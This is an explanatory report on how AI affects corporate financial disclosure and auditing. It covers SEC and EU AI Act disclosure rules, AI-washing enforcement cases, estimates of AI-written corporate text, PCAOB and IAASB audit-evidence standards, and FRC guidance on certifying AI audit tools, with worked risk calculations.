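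The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, rejected the idea at the same meeting. In *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting*, Atkins (2025) said that existing rules already require companies to disclose what is material about AI, and that the agency should not write detailed requirements for "every 'new thing' that affects a business". Commissioner Hester Peirce worried that companies would set up a superfluous AI oversight function just to have something to disclose, according to The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025). The D&O Diary itself thought the proposal didn't go far enough. It would have added disclosures about the risks of using AI and the effects of other people's AI, such as a supplier's or a competitor's.

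In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) start from Atkins's principle but reach the opposite conclusion. They would base disclosure on AI's material effects on a company's operations, customers or results, and make it more comparable, timely and detailed than it is now.

Atkins's argument is good for AI that affects the business, since a company that loses customers to an AI product has to explain the lost revenue anyway. It is weaker for AI used to prepare the report. One company's use of a chatbot to draft a forecast will seldom be material on its own. But if no company discloses this use, investors cannot find out whether such forecasts turn out worse than others, so they cannot judge whether it matters.

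### Regulation S-K in 2026

The SEC has since moved further from the committee's position. In January 2026 it opened a review of all of Regulation S-K. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins (2026) said the regulation had grown "from the size of a gym locker" to that of an AI data centre. He has also spoken favourably of a "materiality overlay", which would let a company omit immaterial information even where an item requires it, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC's Atkins Says No-Action Policy Shift Yields Few Proxy Season Disruptions*. Under such an overlay, even a new item on AI-assisted reporting would produce little disclosure, because most companies could decide that their use was immaterial.

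JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* describes another idea, which is to shorten risk sections by standardising the risks that every company shares, or by protecting companies from liability if they write less. This could help readers more than a label would, because much of the text is defensive boilerplate that a language model can produce at almost no cost.

The amendments the SEC proposed on 13 November 2026 concern executive pay. The agency's rulemaking agenda had scheduled them for October (Cleary Gottlieb, 2026). The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) lists the six items of Regulation S-K it would amend, and none is among the four the committee wanted to use for AI. The existing requirements stay in force while the SEC takes comments, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026).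 In his first speech devoted to AI, Atkins repeated that disclosure "checklists" are no substitute for materiality, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address*.

### False claims about AI

The SEC has been more willing to punish companies for lying about AI, a practice known as AI washing. Its first two cases, in March 2024, were against investment advisers. Delphia had told clients that it used AI to analyse their spending and social media data and pick investments. The SEC found that Delphia had no algorithm that used clients' data, and the firm paid a $225,000 penalty. Global Predictions paid $175,000 after falsely calling itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor".

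The case of Presto Automation is closer to financial reporting because Presto was a listed company. It sold a voice system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants, and did not disclose that the speech recognition in the system it first deployed belonged to another company. It later claimed that its own version removed the need for staff to take orders, although people still had to step in for the vast majority of them. In January 2025, the SEC found that these statements, some of them in official filings, were misleading, and that Presto lacked proper disclosure controls. The SEC imposed no fine, citing Presto's cooperation and poor finances.

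All three cases concerned false claims that people made about AI, not errors made by AI. Delphia's system could not have made an error because it did not exist. If Presto's software had misheard half its orders and Presto had disclosed this, the SEC would have had no case. Atkins describes the approach as neutral about technology, and JD Supra's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI* quotes him as saying that "misconduct remains misconduct, regardless of the medium".

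An AI error in a filing is legally an ordinary misstatement. Fraud under Rule 10b-5 requires intent or recklessness, which is hard to prove if a model generated a false number and everyone believed it. But the SEC can act without proving intent when a company's periodic report is false, and it can act on negligence when a company sells securities using a misleading document. It used both kinds of provision against Presto. The SEC therefore has the power to pursue a company over a hallucinated figure, though its AI-washing cases aren't examples of this.

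More cases are likely. The SEC's enforcement chief, David Woodcock, told Reuters in October 2026 that the agency was reviewing what AI companies tell investors (EconoTimes, *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*, 2026). Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the agency's lawyers are also looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly. Because no rule specifically requires companies to disclose that use, proper disclosure can only mean complying with the general rules on risks, trends and half-truths.

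Punishing false claims about AI but not silence also gives companies a reason to say less about how they use it. A finance director who boasts about AI in the accounts department takes on a legal risk that saying nothing would almost entirely avoid.

### The EU's labelling duty

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires anyone who uses AI to generate or manipulate text published "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest" to disclose that they did so. The duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

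It is unclear whether an annual report meets the first part of this test, because the Act does not define matters of public interest. A report on a large bank's solvency surely concerns one, and EU law requires listed companies to make their reports public. But a report on a small pump maker interests mainly its shareholders and lenders. The duty also covers only text, so an AI-calculated growth rate in a table would probably fall outside it, even though a wrong growth rate can do more harm than a badly written paragraph.

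The exception covers most companies because finance staff review the draft and the board approves it. Article 33 of the Accounting Directive makes the directors collectively responsible for drawing up and publishing the statements and the management report. A company that follows its normal procedure should therefore not need a label, even if a model wrote all the commentary. A label could be needed for text that nobody approves, such as a results summary that a chatbot writes and posts on the investor relations page.

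The Act sets no standard for how carefully the reviewer must read, so a company could argue that a human had reviewed a 200-page draft even if that person skimmed it in an hour. In December 2025 the European Commission published a first draft of a voluntary code on labelling. Under the draft, companies that use the exception would keep a short record, which investors would not see, of who took responsibility for the text and when they approved it.

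Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act separately requires AI developers to mark their systems' output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to give developers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. These marks will be of limited use for annual reports because editing, retyping or converting ordinary text to another format may remove them.

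In October 2025, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) set its priorities for reviewing that year's annual reports: geopolitical risk, segment reporting, materiality in sustainability reports, and errors in the digital tagging of cash flow statements. AI was not among them. ESMA's 2024 statement on AI addressed investment firms that serve retail clients, not companies preparing accounts. The UK has no equivalent of the EU's labelling duty.

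### How much corporate text AI writes

Companies rarely volunteer that they used AI to write a document, so researchers estimate AI use from the text itself. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang et al., 2025) examined more than 537,000 corporate press releases and estimated that AI had written or substantially modified about 24% of the text in press releases by late 2024.

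Their method measures a whole collection of documents and does not try to classify any single one. Language models use some words much more often than people do. Suppose a certain word appears in 1% of sentences that people wrote before ChatGPT and in 5% of sentences that a model writes when asked for the same kind of text. If it appears in 2% of new sentences, the share written by AI, α, solves a simple equation:

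2% = (1 − α) × 1% + α × 5%, so α = 25%

The researchers did this with many words at once and chose the α that made the observed text most likely. When they tested the method on mixtures with a known true share, its estimates were wrong by at most about three percentage points.

That error rate applies to the test mixtures, and estimates from real text can be wrong for other reasons. People pick up words from the chatbots they use, which can raise the estimate. If human writers now put the example word in 1.4% of their own sentences, the same observation implies an α of about 17% instead of 25%. The method also misses AI drafts that people have rewritten heavily, which lowers the estimate. It can't show whether a model supplied the facts or only tidied the grammar.

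The text analysis estimated that AI wrote no more than 4.5% of new disclosure text in 2024, but the share in press releases could be much higher, because lawyers review official filings line by line and companies reuse much of last year's wording in them. The 38% rise in AI-generated sentences in American risk sections is harder to interpret, because it doesn't show how many sentences were AI-generated to begin with. Sentences that a detector flags from before November 2022 are mostly false alarms, since hardly any companies used AI to write text then. If the detector flagged 100 sentences in a sample from before that date and 138 in a sample of the same size from afterwards, about 100 of the 138 could still be false alarms.

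AI-text detectors are not accurate enough to justify accusing a particular company of using AI to write its report. OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023, after it wrongly flagged 9% of human-written texts in tests and caught only 26% of AI-written ones. Newer detectors are far more accurate, but among 3,000 reports written by people, even a 1% false alarm rate would produce 30 false accusations.

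### Should AI-assisted reports carry a label?

Supporters of a label can point to newspapers, where voluntary disclosure has mostly failed. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran a detector on 186,000 articles and estimated that AI had written at least part of about 9% of them. They then read 100 of the flagged articles, and only five disclosed the use of AI. Companies have even less reason to disclose it voluntarily, since doing so gains them little and may alarm investors.

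One objection to labeling reports that used AI is that nearly every report would soon carry the label. If 90% of reports had one, and 2% of those contained a material misstatement compared with 1% of the rest, the average would be 1.9%. An investor who saw the label should then raise their estimate of the risk only from 1.9% to 2%, which is too small a change to be of much use. Supporters could reply that companies should also have to state on the label which material estimates relied on AI output and whether anyone worked them out independently. Far fewer companies would have to disclose that AI drafted a goodwill forecast and nobody recalculated it.

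Opponents also worry that a label would penalize companies for being honest. Schilke and Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025) found in 13 experiments that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less than people who didn't. A careful company that discloses its use of AI might therefore pay more for capital than a careless one that keeps quiet. But the experiments also found that trust fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI. And if every company had to answer the same question, even if the answer was "none", companies could no longer keep quiet.

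A label such as "Prepared with the assistance of AI" might also weaken accountability if readers or the company's own lawyers treated it as a disclaimer. Officers and directors would still be legally responsible for the whole report, and the label could say so. Opponents of labels can fairly reply that if responsibility stays the same, investors should judge the figures and ignore the tools, as they already do with spreadsheets.

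The comparison with spreadsheets is weaker than it looks, because accountants have decades of experience of how spreadsheets go wrong but almost no public record of how often language models cause errors in published accounts. The most useful disclosure would therefore come when a company corrects its accounts. It could add one sentence on whether AI output contributed to the error. This would affect few companies in any year and would not stigmatise careful use. It would miss cases in which the company never learned that a chatbot was involved, but it would begin to show investors and regulators how often AI contributes to errors.

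## When AI output counts as audit evidence

Under auditing standards, evidence from an AI tool must meet the same requirements as evidence from a paper file. It must be sufficient, meaning the auditor has enough of it, and appropriate, meaning it is both relevant and reliable.

Evidence is relevant if it bears on the particular claim the auditor is testing. A company that reports a revenue figure is claiming that the sales happened, that the ledger includes all of them, that the amounts are right and that they belong to this year. Auditors call these claims assertions. The customer's payment for the manufacturer's machine is good evidence that the sale happened, but almost no evidence of how much revenue belongs to this year.

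The reliability of audit evidence depends on its source and how it was handled before it reached the auditor. Even if a copy of the machine contract comes directly from the customer, an LLM's summary of it can't be more reliable than the copy, and may be much less reliable if the model omitted a clause.

The amount of evidence an auditor needs depends on the risk and on the quality of the evidence. More evidence doesn't necessarily make up for poor quality. For example, ten summaries of the same blurred scan by the same model provide little more evidence than one.

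### How risk sets the amount of evidence

In the earlier example, a 5% target for audit risk and a 50% risk of material misstatement allowed a detection risk of 10%. A company's own use of AI can change this calculation. Suppose the manufacturer's staff start drafting revenue entries with an untested tool, and the auditor raises the risk of material misstatement to 80%. The auditor's tests can now have at most a 6.25% chance of missing a material error (5% ÷ 80%), so the auditor has to do more testing or use better tests.

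The auditor's own AI tools affect detection risk. Suppose a contract-reading tool has a 25% chance of missing a material error in revenue, and a separate test of deliveries around the year-end has a 40% chance. If the two fail independently, the chance that both miss it is 25% × 40%, or 10%, which meets the target. But if both use the same incomplete list of sales, both will miss errors in the omitted contracts. In the worst case, the delivery test fails whenever the tool does, so the combined chance of a miss is 25% and audit risk is 12.5%.

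### The American amendments

In June 2024 the PCAOB amended two of its standards to cover technology-assisted analysis, its term for using software to analyse electronic information. The SEC approved the changes that August, and they apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. For companies that report by calendar year, the first audit affected is for 2026, which auditors will normally finish in early 2027.

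AS 1105, the standard on audit evidence, now specifically covers electronic information that a company receives from outsiders and passes to its auditor, such as customers' orders. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, and must then either test whether the company changed the information or test the controls over it. If a company uses an AI tool to copy orders from emails into a database, for example, its auditor can't treat the database as if it came straight from the customers.

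The amended AS 1105 also covers procedures that serve more than one purpose, which are common with AI. For example, an auditor may use a tool that reads every contract to help identify risks. The auditor can also count this analysis as a test of the revenue figure, but only if it is good enough for that purpose.

AS 2301, the standard on how auditors respond to risks, now covers items that meet an auditor's criteria for investigation. Suppose software flags 40 sales that were invoiced more than a month before delivery, and the sales manager says the paperwork was late. The auditor needs more evidence than the manager's explanation, and has to consider whether the 40 sales are misstated, whether a control failed and whether they point to a risk the auditor had overlooked.

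Neither amendment is specific to AI or sets a maximum error rate for a tool. An auditor who uses an LLM has to work out from the general rules how good its output must be.

### The international drafts

In August, the IAASB (2026) published drafts of three revised standards: ISA 330 on responses to risk, ISA 500 on audit evidence and ISA 520 on analytical procedures. Comments are open until 15 December 2026. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final versions for the last quarter of 2027, and the board proposes that they take effect at least 18 months later. For a company that reports by calendar year, the first audit under the new standards would therefore probably cover 2030.

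ISA 500 currently defines audit evidence as the information an auditor uses to reach the conclusions behind the opinion. Under the draft revision, information becomes audit evidence only after the auditor has applied audit procedures to it. The AUASB (2026), Australia's auditing standard-setter, describes this as an "input-output model" and notes that the procedures include evaluating whether the information is relevant and reliable. An LLM's summary that an auditor pastes into the audit file without checking would therefore not count as audit evidence.

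The auditor would also have to evaluate relevance and reliability, where the current standard only requires the auditor to consider them. The AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) lists five attributes of reliability in the draft. For an AI summary of the machine contract, the auditor might check them like this:

| Attribute | Possible check |
|---|---|
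| Accuracy | The summary gives the price as £1.2 million, as the contract does |
| Completeness | The summary mentions any clause that lets the customer reject the machine |
| Authenticity | The customer really signed this contract, and nobody altered the file before the tool read it |
| Absence of bias | The prompt did not push the model towards recording the revenue early |
| Credibility | The contract came from someone who knows the deal and has no reason to mislead the auditor |

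The auditor decides which of the five attributes matter for the purpose of the procedure, then either tests the controls that keep the information reliable or checks the information in some other way.

Authenticity is becoming more important because generative AI makes it easy to forge an invoice or a contract. The IAASB plans to delete a passage in ISA 200 about accepting records and documents as genuine. A March 2026 version of ISA 500 also dropped a sentence telling auditors that they need not consider the authenticity of every document, but the August draft makes that point again.

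In the March version of draft ISA 500, which the AUASB reproduced, an appendix on technology lists factors that may call for a more extensive evaluation. They include large volumes of information, unstructured material such as text, output that needs interpretation, and output that the auditor can't easily trace, replicate or verify. An LLM that reads thousands of contracts could meet all four conditions. But the appendix is guidance, and it doesn't specify how much more evaluation is enough. It also leaves the development and maintenance of tools to the audit firm's own quality system, which usually includes certification.

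Auditors must currently perform substantive procedures, which are tests aimed directly at finding misstatements, on every material type of transaction, balance and disclosure, even where they consider the risk low. The draft of ISA 330 would remove this safeguard. The AUASB's staff warned that risk assessments may be imperfect and controls can fail, and noted that the PCAOB's standards still require such tests.

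Dropping the requirement is riskier if AI helps to assess the risks. Suppose a tool misreads the board minutes, and the auditor therefore identifies no risk in a £30 million inventory balance. Today the auditor must still test the balance and may find the error, but under the draft the auditor might not test it. The IAASB would compensate with better documentation and a "stand-back" step, in which the auditor reconsiders the assessment as a whole. These safeguards would work if the auditor noticed that the inventory was missing from the list of risks, but an auditor who looked only at the tool's summary could overlook it again.

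The draft of ISA 330 would also let auditors rely on tests of a company's controls alone for some risks that are not near the top of the risk scale. An auditor can test a conventional automated control a few times and assume that it works the same way all year, because the program gives the same result for the same input, but an LLM may treat two identical invoices differently. The draft therefore includes guidance on how emerging technologies affect the assumption that automated controls work consistently.

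ISA 520 covers analytical procedures, in which the auditor predicts a figure and compares it with the company's. Under the draft, a prediction used as a substantive test must be precise enough to detect a misstatement. The auditor must also investigate any difference above a threshold. This threshold can't exceed performance materiality, which is set below materiality to leave room for undetected errors. Suppose the manufacturer's auditor sets the threshold at £1.5 million. If an AI model predicts revenue of £402 million and the company reports £400 million, the auditor must investigate the £2 million difference. If the model's predictions are typically wrong by £10 million, the test is useless even when the two figures match.

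The AUASB's staff suggested adding that the data used for a prediction should come from a source other than the figures being tested. This would be useful for AI, since a model trained on the company's own ledger may reproduce the ledger's mistakes.

### How the FRC's contract tool works

The FRC describes a hypothetical contract-review tool that scores contracts for risk so that a human auditor can test the riskiest. This example shows how AI output might fit into a test of revenue. The FRC doesn't give weights or scores, so the ones below are invented.

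When the LLM extracts a passage that may signal risk, it cites the passage's fixed label so an auditor can find the original text. If a contract lets the customer reject a machine until February, the LLM should extract that clause and the passages on maintenance.

For passages that require judgment, the LLM can look up the audit firm's own technical guidance. The prompts instruct it to refer a passage to a human auditor if it isn't confident how to apply the criteria. This helps only with the passages it refers, and it can also be wrong about passages it doesn't refer.

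The tool then adds up the points from the signals. If a right to reject the goods scores 4 points and a bundle of separate promises scores 2, the machine contract gets 6. If the threshold is 5, the auditor tests the contract. The auditor can see which signals led to the score and chooses tests to match, such as asking the customer whether it has accepted the machine.

If the LLM misses the rejection clause, the score is only 2 and nobody tests the contract. The same thing can happen if the extraction prompt didn't cover rejection clauses, if the LLM found the clause but classified it as harmless, or if the firm gave such clauses too little weight. The FRC lists all four as risks. To reduce them, the firm has accounting specialists help write the prompts and set the weights, and it tests each prompt separately before testing the whole tool.

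To set the threshold, the firm starts with the reasonable assurance that the audit needs, subtracts what its other tests of revenue provide, and works out how good the tool must be at finding risky contracts to supply the rest. A lower threshold sends more contracts to the auditor, which can make up for a less accurate LLM but creates more work.

The AI output has two roles in this example. For a contract above the threshold, the auditor uses the score only to decide where to look, and the evidence comes from the auditor's own tests. Most of the danger is in contracts below the threshold, because they get no further testing by default and the low score is part of the reason for leaving them alone.

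The firm in the FRC's example treats the tool's performance in trials as "a good proxy" for its performance on real audits. This is reasonable if the client's contracts resemble the ones in the trials, but much less so if they are written in an unusual way. The audit team may not discover this from the contracts the tool selects.

### What happens with 2,000 contracts

The following numbers are also invented. A company has 2,000 contracts, and 60 of them overstate revenue by £50,000 each, for a total of £3 million. Materiality is £500,000. Assume for now that the auditor finds the error in every misstated contract the tool selects and that the company corrects it.

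| Share of misstated contracts the tool selects | Contracts missed | Revenue still overstated by |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 | £600,000 |
| 85% | 9 | £450,000 |
| 90% | 6 | £300,000 |

If 60 contracts are misstated by an average of £50,000, a tool that finds 80% of them misses 12 and leaves a material misstatement of £600,000 in the accounts. A tool that finds 90% leaves £300,000, which isn't material. But if 120 contracts were misstated, the better tool would also miss 12 and leave £600,000. The result also depends on the auditors' own tests. With 60 misstated contracts, if auditors find the error in only 90% of those they look at, they and the better tool together catch 81% of the errors, and about £570,000 remains.

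An auditor who found 48 misstated contracts would correct them and then estimate how many remained. If the auditor knew that the tool finds 80% of such contracts, the 48 would imply a total of about 60, with 12 still to find. So a tool with a known error rate can be useful even if the rate is fairly high.

Errors are more dangerous when they share a cause. The 60 contracts might all contain the same rejection clause, worded in a way that the LLM doesn't recognise. A tool that found 90% of risky contracts in trials could then miss all 60, leave the whole £3 million in the accounts and give the auditor no sign that anything was wrong.

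### Why a sample can beat a full check

Carefully testing 100 contracts chosen at random can give better evidence than running all 2,000 through an LLM that fails to detect the clause, which would find none of the 60 misstated contracts. The sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them, and on average it will include three. An auditor who finds three errors of £50,000 in a twentieth of the contracts can estimate a total of £3 million and ask the company to look for the rest.

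A random sample is useful because it provides evidence about the contracts that nobody tested, which a selection of risky contracts does not. Under existing American and international standards, an auditor can't project the results from specially selected items onto the rest of the population. In the FRC's example, the tests of high-scoring contracts are therefore strong evidence about those contracts but poor evidence about the others.

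The FRC notes that AI can produce results for an entire population that are less conclusive about each item than traditional testing, and that it may be impossible to compare the two numerically. Auditors must therefore judge how strong the AI results are as evidence, and the FRC warns firms not to overstate this.

An obvious remedy is to test a random sample of the contracts that the tool didn't select. This protects well against the worst case, in which the tool misses every misstated contract. Suppose it selected 150 contracts and left 1,850. If all 60 misstated contracts are among the 1,850, a random sample of 100 has about a 97% chance of including at least one.

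Sampling gives weaker protection against a moderate failure. If the tool found 80% of the misstated contracts, 12 remain among the 1,850. A sample of 100 would miss all of them about half the time, even though their combined misstatement exceeds materiality. To have a 90% chance of including at least one, the auditor would have to test roughly 320 contracts, which might take up much of the time the tool saved. So the auditor also needs good evidence from trials that the tool is accurate, or other tests of revenue that don't depend on it.

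Full-population tools still have an advantage when errors are few and large. If a single contract among the 2,000 overstates revenue by £3 million, a random sample of 100 has a 5% chance of including it. A tool that reliably flags unusual terms would be far more likely to find it. Because random samples can easily miss such items, auditors have long tested the largest and oddest ones separately and sampled the rest. AI gives them a better way to pick out those items.

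### Can more faulty output mean a better audit?

The FRC argues that an auditor may sometimes accept a higher risk of faulty output from an AI tool. If the tool reduces audit risk much more than the alternatives when it works, the overall risk may be lower even after allowing for its faults.

The arithmetic supports this. Keep the risk of material misstatement at 50%, and suppose the traditional procedure has a 10% chance of missing a material error, which gives an audit risk of 5%. An AI procedure has only a 4% chance of missing the error when its output is sound. One time in ten the output is faulty, and then the chance of a miss is 50%. Its overall detection risk is:

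90% × 4% + 10% × 50% = 8.6%

Audit risk falls to 4.3%, so the AI procedure is better despite its faults.

But the advantage disappears if the firm has underestimated how often the output is faulty. At a fault rate of about 13%, the two procedures are equally good. At 20%, the AI procedure's detection risk is 13.2% and audit risk is 6.6%, which is worse than the traditional procedure and above the 5% target. A firm would need many test cases to tell a 10% fault rate from a 13% one. If it ran 100 trials and found 10 faults, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. In its contract example, the FRC says the main methodological risk is that the firm will overestimate how well the tool finds risky contracts.

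An average also doesn't show whether errors are likely to occur together. Human auditors usually make different mistakes on different audits, but if a firm uses the same prompt on 200 audits, a fault in the prompt could affect all 200 in the same year. The average audit risk might still be 4.3%, but investors would face a small chance of many bad audits at once. The FRC's comparison doesn't include this risk.

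When an AI procedure works better than the one it replaces, the auditor must still reduce audit risk to an acceptably low level. If the traditional procedure left an audit risk of 12% and the AI procedure leaves 8%, the firm should probably switch, but if its target is 5%, it should also do more testing.

The FRC is right in principle that it would be a mistake to reject a tool just because its output is sometimes wrong. To apply this argument to a real audit, though, a firm needs a good estimate of how often the tool fails and what happens when it does. The FRC leaves the acceptable level of faults to professional judgment, so two firms could test the same tool, get the same results and reach opposite conclusions.

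### Should auditing standards have special rules for AI?

The IAASB has decided against requirements that apply only when auditors use technology. Its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) argues that, because technology changes rapidly, general principles will stay relevant for longer and leave room for innovation. The drafts use the broad term "technological tools", which covers both simple scripts and AI agents.

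The board's timetable supports this approach. A rule written in 2026 about the weaknesses of today's LLMs would first apply to most companies' audits for 2030. By then, auditors might be using systems with quite different weaknesses, and the rule could require pointless checks while missing the new problems.

Others, including former PCAOB board member Christina Ho and the PCAOB's technology working group, have called for guidance specific to AI. The AUASB supported most of an earlier draft of ISA 500 in 2023, but one of its main reservations was that the draft lacked a focus on technology. The IAASB's *Technology Catalog of Issues* (2026) records a significant amount of feedback on technology from the consultation on that draft, and lists concerns about terminology as a high priority. The main message from the 243 participants at the IAASB's roundtables was that the existing quality management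 standards remain sound but need more practical clarity. Participants also wanted regulators to interpret the standards more consistently.

Consistency matters because an auditor who applies a general principle to a new tool can't be sure that an inspector will apply it the same way. Large firms can employ specialists to work out how the principle applies, but small firms often can't. In its consultation paper *Audit evidence & Risk response* (2026), New Zealand's standard-setter, XRB, expects the new standards to cost smaller practices proportionately more.

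Auditors could easily disagree about what kind of test an AI tool performs. The standards presume a risk of fraud in revenue and treat it as a significant risk. An auditor who responds to a significant risk with substantive procedures alone must include tests of details, which examine individual items. According to the XRB, the new draft of ISA 330 defines a test of details as a way to obtain evidence about each item selected for testing. A firm might argue that an LLM that reads all 2,000 contracts does this, so no person needs to test any of them. An inspector might reply that the LLM only sorts the contracts by risk. The draft also says that substantive procedures "include" tests of details and analytical procedures, where the current standard says they "comprise" them. The new wording allows for other kinds of test but doesn't specify what they would have to achieve.

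The IAASB is more persuasive on binding requirements than on guidance, where its critics have the better case. These positions are compatible because a regulator can revise guidance much faster than the IAASB can revise an international standard. The FRC's guidance already covers hallucinations, prompts and agentic systems in detail, although the standards it sits under mention none of them. Its examples would be more useful if they included numbers, such as how many risky contracts the hypothetical tool missed in trials, and explained why the firm considered that acceptable.

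Some of the missing requirements wouldn't need to mention AI. A standard could require auditors who exclude items from testing, by any method, to obtain separate evidence about those items in proportion to the risk. The rule would apply equally whether auditors rely on an LLM, a spreadsheet formula or a partner's intuition, and it would cover the contracts that the FRC's tool leaves untested.

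## How audit firms approve AI tools

An auditor needs to know how often an AI tool fails before deciding how far to rely on it. An audit team can't easily find this out, because it has one client's documents and no list of correct answers to check the tool's output against. Larger firms therefore test tools centrally and approve each one for a stated use before teams may rely on it, a process called certification. Firms make this decision themselves, since neither the FRC nor the PCAOB approves audit software in advance.

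### Three ways a tool can damage an audit

The FRC's March 2026 guidance is for the central teams that build AI tools. It lists three risks: faulty output, misused output, and an audit method that breaches the standards. A tool that searches a company's contracts for leases could pose any of these risks. International accounting rules require companies to put most leases on the balance sheet, including those in contracts that aren't labelled as leases.

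The output is faulty if the tool misses a lease. An auditor misuses the output if they treat a correct list of leases as a summary of everything important in the contracts. In the FRC's version of this mistake, the auditor then does no other work to find obligations the company may have to record as liabilities. The firm's method is at fault if it lets teams treat the list as proof that the company recorded all its leases, when the tool read only the contracts the company supplied. The audit would then breach the standards even though the tool worked and the auditor followed instructions.

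Faulty output can come from the documents and prompts an auditor gives a tool, as well as from the model. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor uploads last year's memo about the company as background, and its outdated facts change what the tool treats as important. In another, an auditor prompts a tool to evaluate a company's controls one at a time and then combine the results. Each evaluation may be right, but if four of the controls depend on the same overworked accountant, the combined result will make the company look safer than it is.

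Small errors can also grow in agentic tools as one component passes its output to the next. An LLM that coordinates a long task may repeatedly condense its instructions to save space. For example, "Find every lease, including those inside service contracts" could shrink to "find every lease", and the tool would then follow the shorter instruction and could miss the leases inside service contracts.

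### From proposal to release

The FRC treats certification as approval of a tool for a particular job, so a firm starts by defining that job. For example, it might specify "finding leases in retailers' property contracts" rather than "reading contracts", which could cover many different jobs. A firm that defines the job broadly needs fewer certifications but has to do more testing for each.

The firm then examines what goes into the tool and how it works. Specialists read the prompts in the firm's library and check that reference material, such as the accounting manual, is complete and correct. They can't check a prompt that an auditor hasn't written yet, so central testing gives less assurance about a tool with an open chat box. They also review the tool's design. For example, a tool that finds leases might have to cite the clause behind each answer, refer doubtful cases to a person, and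 use a second model to check the first one's output.

The firm should then test the tool's output on hard cases as well as ordinary ones. A standard shop lease is an ordinary case. A haulage contract that reserves three particular lorries for one customer is harder. It probably contains a lease, but probably doesn't if the haulier can swap the lorries whenever that suits its business. The FRC also recommends cases aimed at known weaknesses, such as overconfidence, and a diverse range of cases, because it is hard to predict where an opaque model will do badly. Many of the results take judgment to assess, so the firm should give its graders fixed criteria.

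The firm must also decide how many faults it will tolerate and how serious they can be, based on how auditors will use the output and how closely they will check it. A clean test result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a tool that misses the lease in 5% of contracts would still have almost a 5% chance of getting through 60 test contracts without a miss. To be about as sure that the miss rate is below 1%, the firm would need roughly 300 contracts without a miss. If it suspects that the tool does worse on some kinds of contract, it would need that many of each kind.

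Staff then learn when to use the tool, how to prompt it and how it tends to fail. The firm can also restrict how they use it, for instance by requiring prompts it has tested. The FRC suggests tighter restrictions if the tests covered only a few prompts, small changes in wording affect the results, or a pilot shows that teams misuse the tool.

In a pilot, a few teams use the tool before it is fully certified, often while still carrying out the traditional procedure in full. Doing both is expensive, but it lets the firm compare the tool's results with those of the traditional procedure on a real audit, which it probably won't be able to do after full release.

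After release, the firm monitors the tool for patterns of failure and unexpected behaviour. It may recertify the tool after an update that materially changes its performance, before using it in a materially different way, when faults appear, when the standards change, or after a fixed period.

### What a supplier's model hides

Most audit firms get their LLMs from outside suppliers, who may not tell them what text the models were trained on or how their components work. The FRC doesn't rule out such models, but it says the missing information may affect how much testing a firm should do.

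Testing can't fill every gap in a firm's knowledge of an AI tool. A firm might build its lease test from published contracts and the accounts of the companies that signed them. If the supplier trained the model on the same documents, the model may have memorized some of the answers and so do better in the test than on a client's private contracts. The firm can reduce this risk by writing new test contracts or using unpublished ones, but it can't rule the problem out without the training data. It also can't look up which industries or languages the training data barely covered.

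The supplier may offer a useful report from an independent assessor. But testing the model on general questions shows little about how well it handles leases, for example, so the FRC says the firm may still run its own tests for the intended use. Some firms may prefer to train the model further on their own examples. The FRC points out that this can make the model worse at other tasks and undermine any reliance on the supplier's testing.

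The FRC also suggests having the tool show the reasoning behind its output, so that auditors are less likely to misread it. This helps only to a limited extent, because a model's explanation of its own output can also be wrong.

### The board-minutes example

The FRC groups the safeguards against faulty output into four kinds: tool design, certification, staff training and rules, and human review. Firms may rely more on one kind and less on another. For example, people may review a tool's output less closely if the tool does consistently well in tests. This is sensible only if the tests resemble the real work.

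The FRC's first worked example applies all four safeguards to board minutes, which auditors read to learn about a company and spot risks. A hypothetical firm builds a tool to summarise them. Like the FRC's contract-review tool, it uses prompts written by specialists and cites the passage behind each point. An LLM summarises each meeting separately, then looks for themes across the year and combines everything into one summary. The prompts instruct the LLM to include a matter when its relevance is unclear. The firm tests the tool on minutes from companies of different sizes and sectors, refines the prompts after finding faults, and certifies the tool even though it isn't perfect. In training, the firm warns auditors that the tool sounds confident even when it is wrong, and that the summary doesn't cover everything the company did that year.

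The auditor must still read the minutes to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate, so the tool may not save time. Suppose the board met 12 times and each set of minutes is 15 pages long. Without the tool, an auditor who takes two minutes a page spends six hours reading and two more noting risks and writing them up. With the tool, the auditor still reads for six hours, then spends one hour studying the summary and its citations and perhaps one on the write-up, for the same total of eight hours.

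The tool saves time only if the auditor reads less carefully. If the summary makes two-thirds of the pages seem less important, and the auditor reads them at double speed, the auditor saves two hours. But if the summary left out something important, it would be on those pages.

The better argument for the tool is that it improves the audit. Suppose an auditor working alone misses 10% of the important matters in the minutes, and the summary omits 15%. If the auditor notices everything in the summary and still reads the minutes as carefully as before, the two together miss only 1.5% (10% of 15%). This advantage shrinks if the auditor skims the minutes. Once they overlook more than two-thirds of what the summary omits, the tool makes the audit worse, since two-thirds of 15% is 10%. So the benefit depends on how carefully auditors read the minutes when they already have a summary.

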